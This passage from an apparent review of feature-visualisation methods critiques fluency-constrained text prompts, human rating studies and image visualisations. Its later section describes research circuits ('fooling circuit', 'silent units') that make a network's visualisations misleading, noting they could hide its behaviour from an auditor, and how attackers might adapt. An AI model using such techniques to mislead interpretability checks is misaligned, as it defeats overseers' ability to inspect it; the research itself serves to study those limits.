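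An unchanged average could also result from two opposite effects. Stronger penalties lowered activations on these latents, and prompts with lower activations tended to receive lower ratings. If the penalty lowered activations but the ratings stayed level, better readability might have made up for the loss. Researchers could separate these effects by rating prompts at several values of `λ` and comparing prompts for the same latent that have equal activations but different cross-entropies.

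The correlation between activation and ratings has a different problem, because it compares prompts for different latents. If a latent responds to one distinctive word and GCG finds that word, the activation is high and raters recognise the word at once. If another latent responds to a subtle property of sentence structure, GCG may find only a weak activation, and raters may struggle with any prompt. These two latents would produce a positive correlation even if, for any one latent, prompts with higher activations were no clearer. Adding ten latents with high activations probably also strengthened the correlation by widening the range of activations.

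This objection doesn't apply to ADAPT's higher ratings, since the raters compared prompts for the same latents. ADAPT also reached higher activations than GCG on most latents in the main tests, which fits the idea that prompts that produce higher activations are clearer. However, ADAPT differs from GCG in several ways besides its late fluency penalty, and any of them could have improved the ratings. For example, using tokens to which the model assigns high probability may make a prompt more readable even without a penalty. Rating ADAPT's prompts with and without the penalty would show what the penalty contributes.

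The p-value also overstates the evidence for ADAPT's advantage. Cardoso and colleagues used a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences between paired scores by size and adds up the ranks of the differences in one direction. They report a sum of 4,459.5 and a p-value below 10^−8. With one pair of scores for each of the 60 latents, the sum could not exceed 1 + 2 + … + 60, which is 1,830. The test must have counted several pairs for the same latent as separate observations. Three opinions about the same prompts are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger, though ADAPT may well be better.

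One of the three raters was an author. The random order of the prompts makes this less of a concern, but someone who had worked with GCG and ADAPT for months could probably still recognise their styles. Separate averages for the author and the other two raters would show whether this affected the result.

A more serious limitation is that the raters already knew the latent's explanation. To choose between a score of 3 and a higher one, they had to imagine whether they would have understood the prompt without it. People tend to find a pattern obvious once they know it. In practice, researchers use feature visualisation because nobody has explained the latent yet.

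### Why the top score discourages discoveries

The scale above uses a single score for how well a prompt reveals a feature and how closely it resembles the feature's dataset examples. Thompson and colleagues found that the "example" neuron also responds to the Spanish word "ejemplo". If English examples had suggested that the neuron responds only to English phrases, its response to "ejemplo" would be a discovery. Yet a clear prompt with "ejemplo" would score 4, while a prompt that repeated "for example" would score 5.

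A prompt that reveals something more surprising could score even lower. Suppose a latent responds to both magnets and a card game, but all its strongest dataset examples are about magnets. The explanation would mention only magnets, so a prompt about the card game would look unrelated and score 1, even though it showed the researcher a response that was absent from those examples.

Constructed prompts often activate a feature more strongly than dataset examples do. In ContextBench, EPO's prompts did so on about 95% of latents, even when only outputs with a cross-entropy from 3 to 9 were counted. Some of these prompts may just contain more of what the examples already show, while others may contain something new, and a resemblance rating does not distinguish these cases.

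Resemblance to the dataset examples still matters, because a prompt that looks nothing like them may activate the latent through interference from unrelated features. A better scale would record resemblance separately, so that researchers would test an unfamiliar prompt further instead of giving it a lower score.

### Cases where fluent prompts helped

In some individual cases, fluent prompts do tell people more. In the earlier experiments on Gemma 1 2B, some of the strongest prompts for one latent only repeated the word "quite". These prompts identify the word, but they do not show, for example, whether the latent responds to it anywhere or mainly in front of an adjective. More fluent prompts with lower activations put the word in a sentence, which gives a researcher a possible usage to test.

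Thompson and colleagues got clearer prompts when they measured fluency with a larger language model, which also fits this view because a better language model is less likely to give odd text a high probability. But the improvement in clarity is their impression from experience, and no ratings or published comparison support it.

Constructed prompts have also corrected wrong descriptions of latents. Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE latents, provides dataset examples and automatically written descriptions. Graham and colleagues give two cases:

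- For one latent, the dataset examples suggested that it responds mainly to recent celebrities. EPO and its variants found stronger activations with famous people from the past, so the description was too narrow.
- For another, the description was simply misleading, because the latent responds mostly to the number "1". The EPO methods found specific prompts that activated it strongly.

Something similar happened in the Gemma 1 2B experiments. The researchers first thought that one latent responded to statements that something is prohibited. But EPO's prompts for it were mostly about meetings, so the researchers concluded that their interpretation was probably wrong.

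These corrections were probably not due to fluency. In the case of the number "1", GPT-4o also wrote fluent prompts, using the description and the dataset examples, but the description misled it. The EPO methods succeeded because their search measured the latent's activation at every step, which could reveal that the description was wrong. Fluency may still have made the results easier to read.

To show that fluency itself helped, a study would need to give people GCG's prompts for the same latents and see whether they reached the same conclusions. They probably would for the number "1", since a "1" is easy to spot in gibberish. Fluency might matter more for the celebrities, because a name is harder to recognise when it is split into fragments or mixed with random tokens, and a sentence about someone's life makes it clearer that the latent responds to the person and not just the name.

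### Filler around a few important tokens

Fluent text can also mislead, because readers tend to assume that every part of a sentence is there for a reason. When a latent responds only to the last few tokens of a prompt, a person might base their explanation on earlier words that don't affect the activation.

The token-swapping test that Thompson and colleagues use can find this filler. At every position in a finished prompt, they try 32 replacement tokens and record how much the activation falls with the most harmful and the least harmful one. There are three typical results:

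| Most harmful replacement | Least harmful replacement | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Large fall | Large fall | The exact token matters |
| Large fall | Small fall | Some other tokens would also work |
| Small fall | Small fall | The token is probably filler |

They applied this to prompts for neurons at different depths. The neuron in layer 2 depended on tokens near the end of its prompt, but the neurons in layers 12 and especially 17 also depended on earlier words. This suggests that a fluency penalty may be more useful for features that respond to a long stretch of text. Making the words form a sentence is less likely to add distractions when most of them contribute to the activation.

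However, if a prompt contains two words that each activate the feature fully, replacing either one alone changes little, so the test can make both look like filler. Replacing several tokens at once would reveal their effect.

Gibberish has a small advantage here because nobody expects every token to mean something. Cardoso and colleagues produced the prompt "Avenger/avenulla Rd Avengers is bits" by maximising two latents together, one for the Marvel films and one for words like "bit", and both patterns are easy to see. A fluent sentence about the Avengers might have suggested a specific plot or setting that had nothing to do with either latent.

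### Discoveries that a penalty would discard

A fluency penalty may also remove the most informative part of a prompt. Misspelled and foreign words are unlikely in English text, so they raise cross-entropy even when they show something new about a feature.

The "example" neuron shows how easily this can happen. The table compares three unusual prompts with the fluent prompt ending in "so for example", which has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. The last column gives the values of `λ` at which each unusual prompt scores higher than the fluent one.

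| Prompt contains | Activation | Cross-entropy | Beats the fluent prompt when |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For exampl," | 8.06 | 6.85 | `λ` is below 0.21 |
| "ejemplo" | 7.64 | 9.66 | `λ` is below 0.05 |
| "Exsample" | 5.04 | 3.89 | Never |

For "ejemplo", the limit is (7.64 − 7.34) / (9.66 − 3.48), or about 0.05. EPO used weights from 0.1 to 10, so the prompt with "ejemplo" would score below the fluent one at every weight. The prompt with "Exsample" would score below it even without a penalty, because its activation is lower. Its cross-entropy is close to average for ordinary text, so a misspelling does not always make a prompt improbable overall.

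Thompson and colleagues made these discoveries only because they ran the search 60 times from different starting prompts and looked at the results of many runs. Each run tends to get stuck in a different place, which makes it harder to find the highest activation but produces a useful variety of prompts. Keeping only the best prompt at each `λ` from all 60 runs would have excluded both "ejemplo" and "Exsample".

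A lower limit on cross-entropy can cause a similar loss. One of the Gemma 1 2B latents responds to the same token appearing several times in a row. Repetition makes text very predictable, so a rule that rejects prompts with a cross-entropy below 3 could reject the clearest prompts for this latent. For the "quite" latent, by contrast, repetition told the researchers little beyond the word itself.

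### When a shortcut is informative

A search can also reach its target in an unintended way. In the healthcare story from ContextBench, EPO made "rash" more likely by using "shingles" to suggest the skin condition, although the word was supposed to mean "careless" in the story.

Because of this shortcut, the sentence is useless for studying how the model represents careless decisions. It is still informative about what makes the model write "rash", since it shows that medical words can raise the probability of that token even where the story calls for its non-medical meaning. That could matter to a researcher who had planned to use the token as a sign that the model represents a decision as careless.

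Graham and colleagues make the same point about SAE latents. If a latent responds strongly to particular words regardless of their meaning, a prompt that exploits this reveals a property of the latent. They inspect outputs by hand to separate informative shortcuts from meaningless artefacts, and say that the limits on cross-entropy help discourage the artefacts.

The limits would not reliably exclude a shortcut like "shingles", because the same shortcut fits into a normal sentence. "He wanted it to cover treatment for shingles and fever" is fluent and suits a story about healthcare, but it might push the model towards the medical meaning in the same way. The shortcut would also be harder to notice, because "shingles" looks like an ordinary detail of the plan here but stands out as strange in EPO's broken sentence.

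To see how common shortcuts are, Graham and colleagues inspected 20 of the stories:

| Method | Inserted the target word | Used another meaning of the word | Reversed the sentence with a conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| EPO-Assist | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GCG | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Plain EPO inserted the target word as often as GCG did, so its fluency penalty did not prevent the simplest shortcut. Banning the target word would prevent it more directly. EPO-Assist inserted the word less often, perhaps because GPT-4o rewrote the sentences without being given the target. With only 20 stories, though, the difference could be due to chance.

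EPO also found some solutions that are readable and sensible. In a story about a hiker, the goal was to make "injured" more likely than "triumphant". EPO produced "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear", which gives an ordinary reason for an injury. A researcher could turn this into a hypothesis and test it with other kinds of bad preparation. The "shingles" sentence also suggests testing whether other medical words have the same effect.

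### Testing what people can predict

A study could test what people have learned from a prompt instead of asking them how clear it seems. Paulo and Belrose (2025) use this approach for dataset examples in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They call a latent interpretable if a person can grasp its pattern intuitively, without having to put it into words, and so tell texts that activate the latent from texts that do not.

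In their test, a person sees five short texts, four of which activate the latent to a similar degree, and has to find the odd one out. The authors took the test themselves on 56 latents from a small language model. They were right 65% of the time, and 78% when the texts came from the latents' strongest activations. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The same idea could compare fluent and unconstrained prompts:

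1. Give each participant constructed prompts for a latent, with no explanation and no dataset examples. Some participants get GCG's prompts, and others get EPO's at a low or high `λ`.
2. Show them pairs of new, real texts, one of which activates the latent. Pairs are better here than groups of five, because four activating texts would give away the pattern by themselves.
3. Ask which text in each pair activates the latent.
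4. Compare the results with those of people who saw dataset examples and people who saw nothing.

Such a test would not penalise a prompt for looking different from the dataset examples. If some of the real texts contained "ejemplo", people who had seen that word in a gibberish prompt might do better than those who had seen only "for example". The texts should cover weak activations as well as strong ones, because a prompt that explains only the strongest may mislead people about the rest.

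A language model could replace human participants in much of the testing. On the 56 latents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy correlated with that of the human participants at about 0.84, although the model was somewhat less accurate overall. But gibberish might confuse people more or less than it confuses a language model, so comparing fluent and unconstrained prompts would still require human participants.

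## Do natural-looking images explain how a network treats real ones?

In the two main studies that ran prediction tests of this kind for images, dataset examples helped people at least as much as constructed images did. This may be because the network processes constructed images differently from photographs, and people cannot tell this by looking at the images.

### Choosing between two photographs

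Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested the method from *Feature Visualization*, which combines Fourier coordinates with random transformations. For each of many units in GoogLeNet, participants saw reference images that activated the unit strongly and, in most conditions, others that activated it as little as possible. They then saw two new photographs from opposite ends of the unit's activation range and had to choose the one that activated it strongly. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

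| References | Constructed images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak (10 participants) | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Nine strong and nine weak (second experiment) | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| One strong (second experiment) | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

The constructed images helped, since people who saw no references scored close to 50%. But photographs helped more, and in the first experiment people answered about 3.7 seconds faster with them. Experts did no better than lay people. Units that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were slightly easier than random ones, but the difference was not significant.

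One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage as references because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of these explanations is to predict how a network responds to natural images. That justifies the test, but a high score doesn't prove that people know what causes the activation. A person can match two photographs of birds on branches without knowing whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch.

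### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a test that separates the two. It shows copies of a photograph, each with a square hiding a different part. Someone who knows that the unit responds to the bird in the photograph will choose the copy that still shows it. The MACO and VITAL studies later used similar tests.

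Each of five groups had 50 participants, recruited online:

| References | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Constructed images | About 67% |
| Photographs, alone or mixed with constructed images | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

Photographs lost their advantage over constructed images in this test. Constructed images still did no better than photographs, although their main strength is supposed to be separating causes from correlations. All the references improved people's accuracy by only about 7 percentage points over guessing without them. Simple rules did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy that left more of the main object visible was right about 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy in which the square covered the more uniform area.

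Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better. But the test may have been too coarse, since a square of fixed size can cover only part of what matters, and people did better when the two copies differed more in activation.

### Answering by elimination

Another problem with the older test, in which people choose between two different photographs, is that the weakly activating references can give away the answer, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. If the references show corn and one of the new photographs does too, a person can choose the other photograph without any idea of what the unit responds to.

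To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. Participants should learn almost nothing about the unit from these, so anyone relying on them would score about 50%. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% of the time for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (46 people, 1,840 trials).

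This baseline can change which network seems easier to understand. An earlier study reported a higher score for ResNet-50 (83%) than for ViT-B/32 (80%), but ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its guesswork baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its own.

Elimination cannot fully explain the advantage of photographs in the tests by Borowski and colleagues, because photographs still led by 73% to 64% when people saw a single strongly activating reference and had nothing to eliminate. Elimination may have enlarged the advantage, though. The lead grew to 19 points when people saw nine strong and nine weak references, perhaps because corn is easier to recognise in a photograph than in a constructed image. Seeing more strong references could also explain the increase.

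Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between photographs with two other tasks. For SAE latents from six vision models, participants either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the latent to be active, or described in words what it responds to. The analysis used about 13,400 answers from 377 people. In the clicking task, a click on a spot with average activation scores 50, and a click on the most active spot scores 100.

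| Model | Training | Median score for clicks | Confidence in descriptions (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, although they located its latents least accurately and agreed least when describing them. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has understood a feature, which matters because researchers often choose constraints by how clear the images look to them. Models whose latents are active in small, compact regions scored higher on both tasks.

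This study does not show how much constructed images help, because every participant saw a MACO image together with nine dataset examples and maps of where the latent was active in them. Any of these could have led to a correct answer.

### A circuit with two modes

Tests with people measure how useful a visualisation is, but do not show what happens inside the network. To examine this directly, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues first built networks whose visualisations are unrelated to how the networks process photographs (*Don't trust your eyes*, 2024).

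Their first method adds a "fooling circuit" to GoogLeNet. Suppose unit `F` responds to feathers and unit `D` responds to donuts. The aim is to create a unit `A` that responds to feathers in photographs, but whose visualisation shows a donut. The circuit needs three more units:

- `E` is a small classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a constructed image.
- `B = max(0, D − kE)` passes on the donut activation only when `E` is 0.
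- `C = max(0, F + kE − k)` passes on the feather activation only when `E` is 1.

Here `k` is a constant larger than any activation of `D` or `F`, and the new unit is `A = B + C`. The table shows invented activations with `k = 100`.

| Input | `D` | `F` | `E` | `B` | `C` | `A` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Photograph of a donut | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
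| Random noise at the start of a search | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Finished visualisation | 40 | 3 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

For both photographs, `A` equals `F`. A visualisation search starts from noise, so `E` is 0 and `A` equals `D`. The gradient then contains information only about the donut unit, and each step makes the image more like a donut. The image never resembles a photograph, so `E` stays at 0 throughout.

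Geirhos and colleagues trained `E` on about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from different stages of visualisation searches. `E` classified 99.49% of new images correctly. They then gave every unit in the last layer its own circuit, so that each unit's visualisation showed what a different unit responds to. GoogLeNet's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, because `E` occasionally misclassified a photograph as a constructed image. In another version, they replaced `D` with a unit whose weights stored a picture of the Mona Lisa, and the visualisation showed that picture.

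### Silent units

The second method doesn't need a classifier. It exploits the fact that constructed images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues added a "silent" unit to each of the 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50, which changed the output from `y` to

`y + max(0, s − c)`

where `s` is the silent unit's weighted sum of its inputs and `c` is a threshold that no photograph exceeds. If the highest `s` for any photograph is 10 and `c` is also 10, the silent unit adds nothing to the activation for photographs. But a search that pushes `s` to 60 gets an extra 50 units of activation, and can get more by increasing `s` further.

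The silent unit's weights combine the original unit's weights with an unrelated pattern. The search follows the original unit at low activations and the unrelated pattern once `s` passes the threshold. The network's accuracy did not change, but all 512 units ended up with nearly identical visualisations. Starting the search from a photograph instead of noise did not prevent this.

Someone could use either method to hide a network's behaviour from an outside auditor. Geirhos and colleagues consider this unlikely in most cases and present the circuits mainly as a proof of concept. The circuits prove that a network's behaviour on photographs does not determine what its visualisations look like, but they do not prove that ordinary training produces anything similar.

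### Following images through an ordinary network

To find out whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unmodified GoogLeNet processes photographs and visualisations. They chose ten classes at random and made ten visualisations of each with the method from *Feature Visualization*. The network has 138 layers and sub-layers. At each one, they measured how similar the activations were for three kinds of pairs:

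- two photographs of the same class, such as two cats
- two photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane
- a photograph and a visualisation of the same class

Their measure was rank correlation, which is high when the same units have the highest activations for both images. They then rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity within a class and 0 is the similarity between classes. If two cat photographs had a correlation of 0.40, a cat and an aeroplane 0.30, and a cat photograph and a cat visualisation 0.31, the visualisation would score

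`(0.31 − 0.30) / (0.40 − 0.30) = 0.1`

The scores followed this pattern:

| Part of the network | Rescaled similarity of visualisations to photographs |
|---|---|
| First two thirds of the layers | About 0 |
| Last third | Rises towards the output |

In most of the network, therefore, the activations from a cat visualisation were no more similar to those from photographs of cats than the activations from photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas were. This includes middle layers that earlier research had described as detecting parts of objects. The visualisation still strongly activated the "cat" output.

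The visualisations could have scored poorly simply because they differ from the network's training images. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues used NINCO, a set of photographs of things that belong to none of the ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs from the same NINCO category still had more similar activations than visualisations and photographs of the same ImageNet class did. Unfamiliar subjects alone therefore cannot explain the low scores, though visualisations may differ from the training images in more extreme ways.

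The result is less certain for early layers than for middle ones. Some early layers respond to edges and colours that occur in every photograph, so two cats may be hardly more similar in these layers than a cat and an aeroplane. Rescaling the score then means dividing by the very small difference between these two similarities. Geirhos and colleagues excluded layers where the difference was below 0.01, but a difference of 0.02 would still make the score unreliable.

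The measure also compares each unit at each position in the image. A visualisation with several cat faces scattered across it could activate the right units in the wrong places and score low. Cats appear in different positions in photographs too, so this affects all the comparisons, but probably not equally. Averaging each unit over all positions before comparing would show how much of the mismatch is due to layout.

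The check covered only output units in one network, using one visualisation method. It gives good reason to doubt that these visualisations explain how GoogLeNet processes photographs, but later methods need separate tests.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable. Their theorem assumes that a person knows which inputs activate a unit most and least, and the activation for each. The person then has to predict the unit's activation for any other input.

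Someone who always guesses the midpoint between a unit's highest and lowest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no method of interpreting the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error unless the person also knows a great deal about the unit.

The proof constructs two units with the same extremes that behave differently in between. In this example, the input is a single number from 0 to 1:

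| Input | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second unit | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have their lowest activation at input 0 and their highest at input 1, so the same visualisation fits both. At input 0.5, however, one unit has an activation of 0 and the other has an activation of 1, so the visualisation cannot show whether the activation there is closer to the minimum or the maximum. A person who guesses an activation of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 for both units, and any other guess is further off for one of them.

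These are simple functions made of straight segments that never fall. A neural network can reproduce them exactly, and training can in principle lead to them. Knowing that a unit belongs to a trained network, or that its activation never falls as the input rises, therefore does not guarantee full prediction. A limit on how quickly the activation can change helps only if it is strict. Full prediction is guaranteed only for constants and for straight-line functions of a single number.

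The theorem describes the worst case. It proves that, for almost any unit, some other unit would have the same visualisation, and that predictions would fail for one of the two on at least one input. It does not prove that training is likely to produce the misleading unit, or that predictions fail on most photographs. So it is compatible with the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured. People may do well because real units tend to behave as expected, but they cannot know in advance which units will.

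Geirhos and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to a handful of strongly activating photographs, because two units can respond the same way to all of them and differently to other images. The argument is therefore not a reason to replace constructed images with dataset examples.

### Looking natural and being processed naturally

People judge whether an image looks natural from its pixels, but they can't see the activations in each layer, which determine whether the network processes it like a photograph. A convincing picture of a cat might activate the "cat" output mainly through fine texture, while a crude drawing might activate many of the same units as a real cat. MACO's realistic frequencies and the realistic objects that diffusion models draw make images look more natural. They may also make the activations more natural, but researchers have to measure that separately.

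Stronger constraints would make both deliberate tricks harder. The fooling circuit works only if `E` can distinguish constructed images from photographs, so it would fail if every image in the search looked real to `E`. A search restricted to a generator's images comes closer to meeting that condition than one that starts from noise. But an attacker who knew which generator the researcher used could train `E` to recognise its images.

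Silent units depend on unusually high activations, so keeping activations within the range that photographs produce would avoid triggering them. An attacker could respond by lowering the threshold. Geirhos and colleagues point out that if silent units became active for the top 5% of photographs, even the strongest dataset examples would be misleading. But the change would then affect some ordinary photographs, which should make it easier to detect.

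VITAL addresses the problem in ordinary networks more directly, by making the activations in several layers match those of reference photographs. It would probably do better than older methods on the layer-by-layer check, but partly because the check measures something close to what VITAL optimises. A fairer test would use layers that VITAL did not try to match. Görgün and colleagues found that matching only the first and last blocks of ResNet50 was enough to produce high-quality images, so the blocks in between could be used for this test. If their activations also resembled those for photographs, that would be much stronger evidence that the network treats the generated images like real ones.

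Even an image that the network processes exactly like a photograph can mislead people. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would pass their check, but a person would probably conclude that the unit responds to cows. A strong prior tends to add the cow, which makes this mistake more likely.

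Strict constraints can also hide real structure. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) constructs images to test whether a model represents text and images in similar ways, and treats recognition of those images by an independent model as evidence that it does. People can recognise the images for many concepts, but not reliably. The paper suggests that its constraints may be too restrictive in some cases, and so miss similarities that would appear only in other kinds of images. Making the constraints stricter to help human viewers could miss more of these similarities.

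### What unnatural images can show

Unnatural images can still show how a network behaves outside its training data. The donut visualisation of unit `A` is accurate in this sense, because `A` does respond to donuts when `E` is 0. It would be a mistake to assume that `A` also responds to donuts in photographs, but comparing the donut with the feathers in the dataset examples would expose that mistake. Someone investigating how a network reacts to manipulated images would want to know about the response to donuts, which dataset examples could not reveal.

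*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* uses images of this kind. TRIBE v2 predicts human brain activity from the activations of V-JEPA 2, a model trained on video. The study searches for still images that produce high predicted activity in one brain region and low predicted activity elsewhere. It avoids image generators because a generator might add a face on its own.

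For the brain's face area, the figures behind the fourfold difference mentioned earlier were:

| Image | Predicted activity |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Constructed image | 0.339 |

The constructed image looked much less like a real face than the photograph did, but it had recognisable eyes, a nose and a mouth, so the search found the right subject as well as an extreme response. The factor of four is only a rough guide, because the study used one photograph and one drawing, neither chosen for high predicted activity. Other photographs of faces might have predicted activity closer to that of the constructed image, so the figure is not comparable to the activation ratios reported for text.

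Activation was also a poor measure of how natural the image looked. A colour version reached 0.343, almost the same as the greyscale version in the table, but had a layer of fine, unnatural texture over the face. Among repeated searches, the clearest face did not have the highest predicted activity, so a researcher who kept only the strongest result would have missed it.

The most informative result came from a region that responds to movement. The search could produce only still images, yet all five attempts produced streaks resembling motion blur, with a predicted activity of 0.49. This suggests that the model responds to visual signs of movement even when nothing moves. In earlier brain scans, photographs that imply movement also activated this region in people, which supports that interpretation. It is still unknown whether the model responds to these signs in the same way as to actual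 movement, because testing that would require constructing videos.
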